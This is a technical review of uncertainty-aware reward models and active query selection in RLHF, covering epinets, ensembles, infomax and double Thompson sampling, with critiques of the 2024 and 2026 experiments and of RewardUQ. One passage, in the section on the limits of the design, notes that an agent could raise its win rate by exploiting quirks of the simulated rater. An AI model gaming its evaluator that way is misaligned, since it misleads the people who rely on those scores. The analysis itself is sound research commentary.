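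The test ran for five days, with about 12 million users in each of the treatment and control groups. The treatment produced 17% more impressions overall, where an impression means a video stayed on screen for at least a quarter of a second. Impressions rose sharply for the least-seen videos and fell modestly for videos that already had more. Likes per impression also rose, mainly for videos with few impressions, and users watched a larger share of the recommended videos to the end.

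The improvement was smaller for the "watch score", which records whether a user watched enough of a video given its length. This is surprising because the watch score was the only label used to train the epinet.

The control group's model had neither the epinet nor the small network that came with it. The gains could have come from the small network, from the random variation in recommendations, or from the epinet's estimates of uncertainty. Separating these explanations would require two more groups, one with the small network alone and one in which the system added random noise to its scores.

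It is also unclear how much the model learned from its own exploration, because both groups' models trained on data pooled from many recommendation sources, and only a tiny part of it came from the epinet's recommendations. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the users' embeddings differed enough for the epinet's data to remain useful for its own users, but they did not test this explanation separately.

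Jeon and colleagues tested no ensembles because an ensemble typically needs about 100 particles, which would be infeasible with complete copies of Meta's model. This objection is much weaker for an ensemble of small heads on shared embeddings. For reward models, the test mainly shows that an epinet can run inside a large system with frequent updates. It provides little evidence that an epinet would choose better queries than an ensemble of heads.

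### Epinets in GFlowNets

Muhammad and Lahlou, of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, compared epinets with an ensemble whose members shared most of their network. They used GFlowNets, which build an object step by step and aim to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. A GFlowNet should find every kind of high-reward object, but it can keep producing only the first kinds it discovers.

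In one set of tests, each model moved through a grid with high rewards near the four corners and almost none elsewhere. Muhammad and Lahlou compared a standard GFlowNet, an ensemble of final layers on a shared network, a standard epinet, and their modified epinet, which picks one of its small prior networks at random.

On an 8×8 grid, both epinets learned the reward distribution significantly better than the standard GFlowNet and the ensemble after 100,000 attempts. On a 16×16 grid with only 32,000 attempts, the standard epinet did poorly, with an error similar to the standard GFlowNet's, but the modified epinet found all four corners. Both epinets also did better than the ensemble on four-dimensional grids.

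The ensemble had a disadvantage that would not apply to a typical reward model, where every head can learn from every choice. After each attempt, the procedure updated only the ensemble member that had made it, so with ten members each final layer would learn from about a tenth of the data. An epinet uses the same learnable weights for every index, so every attempt trains all of those weights.

The modified epinet's success is also hard to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from extra randomness rather than better uncertainty estimates. The published pseudocode samples a new prior network at every step of an attempt, so the epinet doesn't use one plausible function throughout.

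On larger grids, the gains were small and there was no ensemble for comparison. The standard epinet reduced the error by 5% on a 64×64 grid and 6% on a 128×128 grid, while the modified version reduced it by 10% and 6%. In a separate test, a small transformer generated balanced strings of brackets. Adding an epinet raised the number of different valid strings from 207 to 260 at length 16, and from 120 to 135 at length 32. Muhammad and Lahlou report these counts without margins of error.

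### Active learning for regression

How a learner uses its uncertainty estimates can matter as much as the model that produces them. Guilhoto and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied this for regression, where the label is a number or a list of numbers. They compared rules for choosing data, using ensembles of eight networks in their main experiments. They describe how an epinet would fit their framework but do not compare epinets with ensembles.

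In the most demanding test, the networks predicted the positions of five linked particles, each of which could settle in one of two places. After 1,100 labels, the losses on new data were:

| Rule for choosing data | Loss |
|---|---|
| Mutual information bound | 71 ± 8 |
| Variance across the ensemble | 122 ± 11 |
| BAIT | 281 ± 15 |
| Core-Set | 304 ± 55 |
| Random choice | 518 ± 60 |

The researchers' own rule, the mutual information bound, estimates how much knowing the index would reduce uncertainty about the label. BAIT uses the network's gradients, and Core-Set picks examples that are far apart in the embedding space.

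Variance did worse than the mutual information bound because two networks can predict the same average position while disagreeing about whether the particle is on the left, on the right, or equally likely to be on either side. This problem does not arise for a single preference label, which has only two possible outcomes, so reward functions that agree on the probability of one outcome agree on the whole distribution. Consistent with this, variance and BALD gave almost indistinguishable results in the BERT study.

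Core-Set, which uses no uncertainty estimate, roughly tied with the mutual information bound on the other two benchmarks. On a synthetic materials problem, both had a loss of 1.99 after 550 labels, compared with 2.06 for variance and 2.21 for random choice. A reward-model experiment that compares uncertainty only with random choice could therefore attribute to uncertainty savings that come from a more varied set of queries.

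## The 2024 experiment: choosing queries for a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) compared several rules for choosing queries, some of which used uncertainty estimates. The language model stayed fixed, and only the reward model learned. The program that trained the reward model, called the agent, also chose the queries.

### The pipeline

The language model was Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and the prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset of requests for help. Each round had five steps:

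1. The agent receives 32 prompts.
2. Gemini Nano generates 100 candidate responses to each prompt.
3. The agent picks two of the 100 responses, which makes one query per prompt.
4. A simulator built on Gemini Pro, a far larger model, chooses one response from each pair.
5. The agent stores the 32 choices and updates its reward model.

The store holds the 3,200 most recent choices. After 40,000 queries, or 1,250 rounds, it has dropped 92% of the choices. The dropped choices can affect the reward model only through its current weights.

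To measure performance, the researchers took 2,048 new prompts and had Gemini Nano generate 100 responses to each. For each prompt, the agent chose the response its reward model scored highest, and the researchers compared it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the agent's response. An agent that chose among the 100 at random would have a win rate of about 0.5.

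### The simulated rater

The simulator is a reward model that the researchers trained on human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. On held-out data, it predicted the human choice 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. For each query, it scores both responses, turns the scores into choice probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picks a response at random according to those probabilities.

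These choices are noisy. If the simulator answers the same query twice, the two answers match with an average probability of about 0.62. For a query on which it chooses the first response with probability p, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², so p(1 − p), the aleatoric variance of a label, averages about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. Even a perfect model of the simulator could predict at most about 75% of its choices.

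Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute most of this noise to differences between raters, because one person would rarely give inconsistent answers to the same query. If so, the agent learns the preferences of a pool of people.

### An ensemble of ten heads

The ENN in this experiment was an ensemble of ten small heads, not an epinet. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units and took the last-layer embedding from Gemini Nano's frozen backbone as input. The epistemic index selected one head. The agents without uncertainty estimates used a point estimate from a single head of the same size.

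The training loss was the average of the ten heads' Bradley-Terry losses, plus a penalty on the distance between the weights and their random starting values. The penalty weakened in proportion to the number of choices collected. In a linear model, this penalty has the same effect as a fixed prior network, because the starting weights act as the random function and training learns only the change from them.

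The loss did not perturb the labels or leave any out, so with labels as noisy as the simulator's, the heads could have come to agree too soon, as in the earlier regression example. The researchers tuned the scale of the heads' outputs, which controls how much the heads differ, but this is only a partial remedy.

Double Thompson sampling, the best of the selection rules, improved as the ensemble grew, but the gains levelled off at around ten heads. Dwaracherla and colleagues call their architecture "particularly simple". They point to the better trade-offs between computation and uncertainty quality in the original ENN paper, and suggest that ENNs based on transformers might do better as the amount of feedback grows, but leave both ideas to future work.

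### Four rules for choosing a pair

The study compared four rules:

- **Passive exploration** draws two different responses from the language model and ignores the reward model. This is the usual practice in RLHF.
- **Boltzmann exploration** uses a point estimate. It draws two of the 100 candidates without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward / temperature). A low temperature favours the highest-scoring responses, and a very high one makes the choice nearly random.
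- **Infomax** uses the ENN. It draws 30 epistemic indices, calculates the choice probability for every pair of candidates under each index, and picks the pair whose probability has the largest variance. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs.
- **Double Thompson sampling** also uses the ENN. It draws one index and takes the best response under it, then draws a second index and takes the best response under that. If both draws give the same response, it redraws the second index up to 30 times and then falls back on a random response.

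Boltzmann exploration did best among the tested rules that needed only a point estimate. The researchers tried temperatures from near zero to 1,000, and low ones worked best. Taking the top-scoring response first and drawing only the second at random did not improve on this, even after tuning.

### How infomax and double Thompson sampling differ

Suppose there are three candidate responses and three equally likely indices, with these rewards:

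| Response | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 |

The next table shows the resulting choice probabilities, with their sample variance across the three indices in the last column:

| Pair | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.020 |
| A over C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.043 |
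| B over C | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.055 |

Infomax picks B and C, because that probability varies most for that pair. Double Thompson sampling almost always picks A and B, because A is the best response under indices 1 and 3 and B is the best under index 2. C is not the best under any index, so it can enter the query only through the random fallback, which is extremely unlikely here.

The probability that B is the best response starts at 0.33, the probability of index 2. If we update the index probabilities with Bayes' rule, a choice between A and B changes this to 0.23 if the rater picks A and 0.45 if the rater picks B. A choice between B and C leaves it at 0.33 or 0.34. The infomax query gives more information about the reward function as a whole, but almost none about which response is best.

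In this example, Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature would also pick A and B, which have the highest average rewards. If we added a response D with a reward of 4 under index 1 and 0 under the other two, its average would be 1.33, less than A's 2 and B's 1.83, so Boltzmann exploration would still pick A and B. Double Thompson sampling would include D in about two-thirds of its queries, because D is the best response under one of the three indices.

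The study gives infomax's choice probability as R / (R + R′), where R and R′ are the two rewards, without the exponentials of the Bradley-Terry formula. The version that Dwaracherla and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2024 has the same expression. It would give B a probability of 1.5 / (1.5 − 2) = −3 of being chosen over C under index 3. The omission is probably an error in notation, since the training loss in the same paper includes the exponentials, and Asghari and colleagues include them when they define the rule again in 2026. A program using the printed formula would also be unlikely to perform as well as infomax did early in the experiment.

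### Results

Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate of the four rules, averaged over five random seeds. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept selecting queries that gave information that did not help find the best responses, as in the example above.

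The tenfold reduction in queries depends on the win rate at which it is measured. All the win-rate curves appeared to level off. Where the passive curve is nearly flat, passive exploration needs a very large number of extra queries to make up a small difference in win rate, and the ratio is infinite at any win rate it never reaches. The researchers saw the advantage growing with the amount of feedback, although they acknowledge that their plots are not conclusive. They speculate that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, but curves that level off within tens of thousands of queries only weakly support that extrapolation.

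Double Thompson sampling needs fewer labels than passive exploration but more computation. Passive exploration generates two responses per query, so 30,000 queries require about 60,000 responses. With 100 candidates per query, double Thompson sampling requires 300,000 responses for 3,000 queries, five times as many. The extra computation is still worthwhile when people supply the labels.

Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the limited capacity of the reward models. However, in their tests of prediction quality, widening the point estimate's hidden layers from 128 units to as many as 2,048 brought no substantial improvement. This suggests that the frozen embedding limited performance more than the size of the head did.

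### Joint predictions of choices

The researchers also measured the quality of the reward models' predictions after training each on 40,000 queries. The point estimate and the ENN had similar marginal losses, but the ENN did much better on joint predictions, which the researchers tested with dyadic sampling. The image benchmarks showed the same pattern, although the ENN here used an ensemble of heads instead of an epinet.

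This is in one respect a better test than the ImageNet one, where false certainty can improve the score. Here the researchers scored predictions against the simulator's choice probabilities, so a model that was certain under every index would do badly on any query where raters disagree.

The comparison was only with a point estimate, under which repeated labels are necessarily independent. It shows that the disagreement among the ten heads is informative, but not that the amount of disagreement is right or that ten heads do better than an epinet would. Dwaracherla and colleagues call the test a "sanity check". They also used the joint loss to choose the learning rate, though the same rate was best for choosing queries.

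### One prompt on which the agents disagreed

To illustrate how uncertainty estimates help, the researchers followed one evaluation prompt through training. They compared the responses that double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration settled on. The simulator picks the double Thompson response 57.5% of the time.

Both agents at one point predicted a probability below 0.5, which favours the wrong response. The ENN's interval of two standard deviations around its prediction still extended above 0.5, so that agent remained uncertain which response was better. After 40,000 queries, its prediction was above 0.5, while the prediction under Boltzmann exploration was below 0.5.

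A preference of 57.5% corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.3. Someone who asked the simulator about only this pair would need nearly 180 answers for the expected result to be two standard errors from an even split. The agents' predictions must therefore have depended mainly on what they learned from other queries. The case fits the researchers' explanation that uncertainty estimates allow an agent to recover from mistakes, but they chose a prompt on which the two agents ended up disagreeing. Measuring how often such recoveries happen would require a count over many prompts.

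### Uncertainty estimates or the selection rule?

Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration use different reward models and different selection rules, so the gap between their results does not show how much the uncertainty estimates alone help. An ensemble might help because averaging ten heads gives better predictions. The two reward models have similar marginal losses, so better predictions are unlikely to explain much of the gap, but an agent that trained the ENN on passive queries would have tested this directly.

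Comparing double Thompson sampling with a one-head version better isolates the effect of disagreement among the heads. With one head, every index would give the same best response, so the agent would always use the fallback and compare that response with a random candidate. The researchers tested nearly this rule with a point estimate, because the variant that always takes the top-scoring response first approaches it at high temperature. That variant did not improve on ordinary Boltzmann exploration at any temperature, whereas double Thompson sampling with ten heads did much better. Together with the gains from larger ensembles, this is good evidence that disagreement among the heads helped.

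The comparison with infomax shows the effect of the selection rule more directly, because both agents used the same kind of ENN. The researchers tuned the two agents separately. Infomax benefited from more training steps per round, while the other agents began to overfit. Infomax still fell far behind, so uncertainty estimates were not enough without a suitable rule for using them.

Which rule is suitable seems to depend on the purpose of the data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also used an ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone, but collected one query per prompt from a pool of 30 language models, with a language model as the judge. Its researchers then trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The scores rose from a base of 0.290 by these amounts:

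| Rule | Gain |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 |

Differences below 0.02 are within the noise, so infomax and random pairs roughly tied, and double Thompson sampling was clearly worse than both. The researchers found that double Thompson sampling often paired two strong responses, which gave the new reward model a weak training signal. In the 2024 experiment, the reward model only had to pick the best of 100 responses from one language model, and training on comparisons between strong responses helps with that. A reward model that must also recognize bad responses from many sources needs some bad responses in its training data.

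The two versions of infomax also differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* calculates upper and lower bounds on each response's reward separately, then picks the pair with the widest range of possible choice probabilities. This leaves out the correlation between the two rewards, which the 2024 version captures by scoring both responses under the same index.

### Limits of the design

The simulator both supplied the labels and judged the results, so an agent could raise its win rate by learning to exploit a quirk of the simulator that no person shares. The simulator also drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, which the agents assumed in training but human choices may not follow. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a much larger model for the simulator so that its preferences would be more complex than the agents could represent. This makes the task more realistic, but it does not replace a test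 with people.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes more precautions in a similar experiment with a frozen Gemma 2 backbone. It trains a reward head on queries from an existing pool of preference pairs, then selects the best of eight responses and scores the selected responses with two separate open-source reward models. It also uses 50 random seeds, compared with five in the 2024 study.

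Dwaracherla and colleagues selected the best of 100 responses instead of taking the usual step of training the language model on the reward, because selection needs less computation and avoids the delicate tuning of reinforcement learning. But selection can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of 100, while training can change a language model's behaviour much more. The candidates also came from the same distribution throughout, so the reward model never had to score the new kinds of response that a changing language model produces. Uncertainty estimates could matter more when the language model changes, and they would be harder to get right.

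The query counts don't include tuning. The researchers tuned each agent for performance, trying three learning rates, five penalty strengths and three numbers of training steps per round, plus three output scales for the ENNs. With a simulator, repeating the data collection for each setting takes only computation. With human raters, every repetition would need new labels, and a few full runs could use as many labels as the method saves. A developer would have to choose the settings in simulation and hope that they also work with human raters.

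## The 2026 experiment: training the language model while collecting feedback

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari et al., March 2026) trains the language model while the choices are still arriving, whereas the 2024 experiment kept it fixed. The reward model therefore has to score responses that change from batch to batch, and its errors affect what the language model learns to write. The ENN is again an ensemble of heads, but it is larger and now has prior networks.

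### Four training schemes

The language model being trained, called the policy, is a nine-billion-parameter member of Gemma, Google's family of open models. There are about 200,000 training prompts. A simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data supplies every choice. Win rates compare the policy with a baseline, which is the same model after supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example responses. The study compares four algorithms:

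- **Offline RLHF** collects a fixed set of choices, fits a reward model to them and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic RLHF** repeats that cycle, so that later choices concern responses from an updated policy.
- **Online RLHF** updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 choices.
- **Information-directed exploration** adds an ENN to online RLHF and chooses queries by infomax.

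In the online scheme, each batch of choices first updates the reward model. The policy then learns through a variant of REINFORCE, which makes a response more likely when its signal is positive and less likely when the signal is negative. The reward model provides these signals by comparing pairs of responses.

For each of the 64 prompts, the algorithm compares the two responses from the query, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen sampled responses. It then takes 64 new prompts, samples sixteen responses to each, and compares the highest with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. It uses each pair in both orders, so a batch of 64 choices produces 512 signals from 256 comparisons. The simulator has judged only about a quarter of those pairs. For the rest, the policy relies entirely on what the reward model has learned from other choices.

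### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal. Suppose the reward model gives the better response in a pair a signal of 0.2 and the worse one −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 would change these to 0.25 and −0.15. They use it to prevent "tanking", a collapse in performance that they describe as common during RLHF.

It is not obvious why this should work. A constant nudge would make no difference on average if the responses were ordinary random samples from the policy and each update were tiny, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. But this algorithm selects its pairs by reward, and its updates have a finite size, so the nudge can have an effect. One plausible explanation is that equal and opposite signals can lower the probability of both responses when they share most of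 their wording, which moves the policy towards text unlike either. The nudge would counteract this by favouring text the policy already produces.

### An ensemble with 100 prior networks

The reward model with an ENN has three kinds of head on one backbone:

- a point-estimate head with two hidden layers of 1,024 units;
- 100 prior networks with two hidden layers of 256 units;
- 100 trainable networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

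The epistemic index z is a whole number from 0 to 100. When z is 0, the model returns the point estimate. For any other value, the reward includes the sum of the outputs of prior network z and trainable network z. The study uses only the point estimate to train the policy and uses the other 100 values of z to choose queries, so it doesn't test whether penalizing uncertain rewards would help.

After each batch of choices, the algorithm updates the model in two stages. It first trains the point estimate and the backbone together. It then freezes the backbone and updates each of the 100 trainable networks separately, with the same loss. Freezing the backbone has the same purpose as the stop gradient in an epinet.

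Training the backbone changes the outputs of the prior networks even though their weights are fixed, because they take the backbone's embedding as input. The same response can therefore receive a different prior reward later in training, and the trainable networks have to offset a prior that keeps changing. This change might usefully preserve some disagreement among the particles, or it might add variation unrelated to missing data. The theory of prior functions assumes fixed functions of the input, so it does not show which effect to expect.

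The trainable networks all learn from the same choices, and the described procedure neither perturbs nor omits any labels. The earlier analysis of linear models suggests that such an ensemble will underestimate its uncertainty where labels are noisy, even with prior networks. Infomax uses only the ranking of pairs by uncertainty, so a uniform underestimate would do little harm, but one that varied across subjects would distort the choice of queries.

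### Checking the parameter count

Asghari and colleagues say that the additional heads increase the number of parameters by "well under 5%". The layer widths they give imply a larger increase. *Gemma 2* (2024), the Google DeepMind report on the model family that they cite, gives the nine-billion-parameter model an embedding width of 3,584 and a total of 9.24 billion parameters. If the reward model uses that backbone, the heads contain:

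| Part | Parameters per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate head | 4,721,665 | 4.7 million |
| 100 prior networks | 983,809 | 98.4 million |
| 100 trainable networks | 4,721,665 | 472.2 million |
| **All heads** | | **575.3 million** |

The total is 6.2% of the original model. Without the prior networks, whose weights never change, it would still be 5.2%. One guess is that the mismatch comes from a misprinted width, because trainable networks with hidden layers of 256 units would bring the increase down to about 2.2%. Another is that the heads receive a compressed version of the embedding.

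The difference has little effect on the computation needed to run the model. The backbone processes every token of a response, while the heads run once on the final embedding, so for a response of 200 tokens the additional heads would add roughly 0.03% to the multiplications. Their share of the memory would also be smaller with a larger backbone. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose embedding has 4,608 entries, the same heads would add about 2.6% to the memory.

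An epinet with the same hidden layers and an index of 30 entries would need about 5.8 million parameters, including its prior network, or 1% of what the 100 pairs of networks need. This would cut the overhead from 6% to almost nothing.

### Choosing one pair from sixteen responses

For each prompt, the policy generates sixteen responses, which form 120 pairs. Infomax uses the variance across all 100 particles to pick one of these pairs for the simulator.

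Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, without giving reasons. The pair with the smallest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would show which answer raters consider correct. Another prompt asks for the main reason behind a 1933 order against hoarding gold. The least informative pair is two nearly identical sentences, while the most informative pair is two longer answers that support the conclusion with different reasoning.

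These examples come from the ENN before it had learned from any choices in the experiment, so its disagreement reflects random networks applied to the backbone's embeddings. Random networks tend to give similar outputs for similar embeddings, so the pairs show that the backbone places responses with different meanings farther apart. They don't show that the ENN can identify gaps in its training data.

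A rule that picked the two responses with the most distant embeddings might initially choose many of the same pairs as the ENN-based rule. Their choices should diverge as training continues, because only the ENN-based rule can stop selecting a pair once the ENN has learned that one response is clearly better. None of the four algorithms uses a distance rule, so the study does not show how much of the gain comes from variety alone. The Core-Set results from Guilhoto and colleagues are a reason to test this.

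### Splitting the tenfold gain

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Several changes to the algorithm together produced this tenfold gain. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, notes that periodic and online RLHF both improved on offline RLHF but fell short of information-directed exploration.

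Gains in data efficiency from successive changes multiply. In a hypothetical case where online RLHF needed 50,000 choices to reach the same win rate, the change from offline to online training would account for a factor of 4 and the final step for a factor of 2.5. Online RLHF also beat offline RLHF in the actual results, so the final step must account for less than the full gain. The tenfold figure in the 2024 experiment came from a different comparison, in which both agents updated their reward models as choices arrived and differed mainly in how they selected queries.

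Even the final step adds more than uncertainty, because information-directed exploration uses a larger head with two hidden layers for the point estimate, while the other algorithms use a linear head. The larger head might learn better from the same choices. Running online RLHF with the larger head, but without changing how it chooses queries, would separate the effect of the head from the effect of using uncertainty.

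The algorithm uses the query pair to update the policy as well as to train the reward model, so infomax changes the comparisons that train the policy in addition to the labels. A cleaner test would select the policy's training pairs the same way for both algorithms.

The win-rate curves for the four algorithms do not isolate the effect of the nudge. Measuring it would require running both online algorithms with and without the nudge. Asghari and colleagues credit the nudge with making the gains from online training possible. If training would collapse without it, its contribution isn't a fixed share of the tenfold gain, because the online algorithms might do well for a while and then lose most of their advantage.

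The researchers also compare answers to a word problem that asks how far someone walked at 10 km/h, given that they would have gone 20 km farther at 14 km/h. The policy from information-directed exploration correctly answers 50 km. The offline policy sets up the right equations but makes an arithmetic mistake and concludes that none of the options is correct. Asghari and colleagues chose this example because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how often the policies differ in this way.

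### The thousandfold projection

The study also projects that the new algorithm with one million choices would match offline RLHF with one billion. To make this projection, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of each algorithm:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The win rate is 0.5 when n equals a and approaches 1 as n grows. The exponent b determines how quickly it does so.

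Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices needed to match n online ones. The gain, which is the ratio of the two numbers, is proportional to

n^(b_online / b_offline − 1).

If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10 however much data arrived. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at one million, it has to grow by a factor of 100 while n grows by a factor of 50. The ratio of the exponents must then be 1 + ln 100 / ln 50, or about 2.2. Small changes in this ratio have large effects:

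| Ratio of exponents | Gain at one million choices |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 2,390 |

The thousandfold gain therefore depends on measuring both slopes accurately. Asghari and colleagues give the form of the curve without the fitted values, so the win rates and exponents in this example are again invented. Suppose offline RLHF has a win rate of 0.70 at 200,000 choices and an exponent of 0.10. If the exponent were 0.12 instead, with the same win rate at 200,000 choices, the projected gain would fall from 1,000 to about 240. Yet the two offline curves would differ by less than 2 percentage points at 20,000 choices, and variation between training runs could easily hide a difference that small.

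The projection also extends the offline curve from about 200,000 choices to one billion, a factor of 5,000. The assumption that win rates approach 1 matters over that range. For some prompts, such as a request to label a comment "positive" or "negative", the baseline already gives an answer that no response can clearly beat. Even a perfect policy would win these comparisons only about half the time. If one prompt in ten were like this, the highest possible average win rate would be 0.95, and the fitted curves would become inaccurate as either algorithm approached that limit.

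A lower limit would not necessarily reduce the gain, since the ratio can grow without bound where the curves flatten, as in the 2024 experiment. The measured result of about tenfold is much firmer evidence than the projection. The Weekly Salt also treats the projection with caution because it comes from extrapolated curves.

### Why infomax worked better here

Asghari and colleagues built their best algorithm on infomax, although it had performed much worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Dwaracherla and colleagues noted at the time that infomax can use queries on responses already known to be poor. The differences between the experiments suggest several explanations, but no published test distinguishes between them.

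The most likely explanation is that the policy can now learn from information about poor responses. In 2024, the reward model only had to find the best of 100 responses, so scoring a bad one more accurately did not help. In 2026, the policy update repeatedly compares high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, and an error in either score gives the policy a wrong signal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* supports this explanation, since it also found that infomax did better than double Thompson sampling when the data had to train a general reward model.

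The pool of candidates Infomax chose from also changed, from 100 responses by a fixed language model in 2024 to 16 by an improving policy in 2026. If rewards were normally distributed, the best and worst of 100 responses would be about 5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 3.5 for 16. A smaller pool contains fewer extremely bad responses, and training should make them rarer still, which leaves fewer for Infomax to waste queries on.

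The larger ensemble may also have helped. Choosing the pair with the largest estimated variance favours pairs whose variance is overestimated by chance. Estimates from 100 particles are less noisy, and so less prone to this error, than estimates from the 30 indices drawn in 2024, which could select only ten distinct heads. The 2026 heads also had separate prior networks, which could maintain useful disagreement for longer.

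These results do not show that infomax was the best available rule. The experiment did not include double Thompson sampling, so it compared infomax only with methods that lack uncertainty estimates. The main comparison was also made at 20,000 choices, half the length of the 2024 experiment, where infomax's weakness appeared later in training. Asghari and colleagues list better exploration algorithms as a direction for further work.

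### The simulator and the missing replication

As in the 2024 experiment, the same simulator supplied the labels and scored the final policies. This limitation is more serious when the policy changes, because the simulator was trained on human judgments of other models' responses. Its scores may become less reliable as the policy's responses become less similar to those.

Online training lets the reward model correct its mistakes about new kinds of response, but only by the simulator's standards. If the simulator overrates a style, an algorithm that learns faster from the simulator's feedback may also adopt that style faster, which will raise its win rate. With human raters, the corrections would reflect human preferences, so online training could still have a large advantage, but its size is uncertain without fresh human labels. The Weekly Salt considers the result solid within the simulator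 but doubts that the same scaling would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

Human feedback would also be harder to collect on this schedule. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and each round's responses depend on the policy from the previous round. Offline RLHF can send raters all its queries at once. A developer would have to weigh needing fewer labels against waiting for each batch.

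Other researchers would have trouble reproducing the experiment exactly. Gemma's weights are public, but the simulator depends on Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose weights are not. The description of the ENN gives the number and size of the networks but not the scale of the prior networks' outputs, a setting that strongly affected performance in the epinet experiments. Asghari and colleagues mention neither repeated runs with different random seeds nor margins of error for the win rates, so it is hard to tell how much the curves would vary. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

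## Comparisons of uncertainty methods on reward models

Three studies by other groups provide a more independent check on uncertainty estimates for reward models. *RewardUQ* compares uncertainty estimates on existing preference data, while *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *ActiveUltraFeedback* use such estimates to choose queries. All three use small heads on a frozen backbone, and none tested an epinet or collected new labels from people. The survey in *RewardUQ* of earlier uncertainty-aware reward models doesn't list an epinet either.

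### Four methods on the same data

*RewardUQ*, which ETH Zurich researchers published in February 2026, compares four methods:

| Method | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 heads on a frozen backbone, each with two hidden layers of 128 units |
| LoRA ensemble | eight sets of small trainable matrices inside the backbone, each with its own linear head |
| Dropout | 20 random masks on the last-layer embedding of a fine-tuned language model |
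| Bayesian linear head | a Gaussian distribution over the weights of one linear head on a frozen backbone |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the backbone's features and uses little extra memory, but each of the eight ensemble particles then needs its own pass through the backbone. The dropout method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward depends on how much more probable training has made that response.

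The Bayesian linear head is the closest of the four to an epinet. Osband and colleagues proved that, in regression, a linear epinet approaches exact Bayesian inference as its index dimension grows. The Bayesian head approximates that inference directly. For a response with embedding e, its uncertainty is

√( eᵀ H⁻¹ e ), where H = λI + sum over choices of (e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)ᵀ.

Here e⁺ and e⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the prior. The uncertainty is large when e points in a direction in which the training pairs rarely differed.

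A more accurate formula would weight each choice by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when it is 0.95. The researchers left out these weights because recalculating them after every update takes a lot of computation. Their version therefore counts a nearly certain choice as just as informative as an even one.

They started from two families of backbone. The Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general language models. The Skywork models, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen 3 models already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers chose settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 preference pairs, and repeated the training on sets of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They tested every model on the RewardBench benchmark. They ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters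 because of the computation required.

### How the ranking works

Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u for every response, from which the researchers build the interval r ± βu. They call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

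C is the share of all queries on which the model is confidently right, W is the share on which it is confidently wrong, and a is its accuracy. Suppose a model has a = 0.8, C = 0.50 and W = 0.05. Its score is 0.595 − 0.139, or 0.46. If narrower intervals raised C to 0.70 and W to 0.15, the score would fall to 0.42, even though accuracy stayed the same.

The study also measures calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It uses one measure for the predictions and another for the bounds that the intervals imply. Neither measure is enough on its own. Since the researchers count every pair in both orders, a model that predicts 0.5 for every query has perfect calibration. The measure for bounds penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so bounds of 0 and 1 would also score perfectly. The ranking score partly makes up for this, because a model with very wide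 intervals makes no confident predictions.

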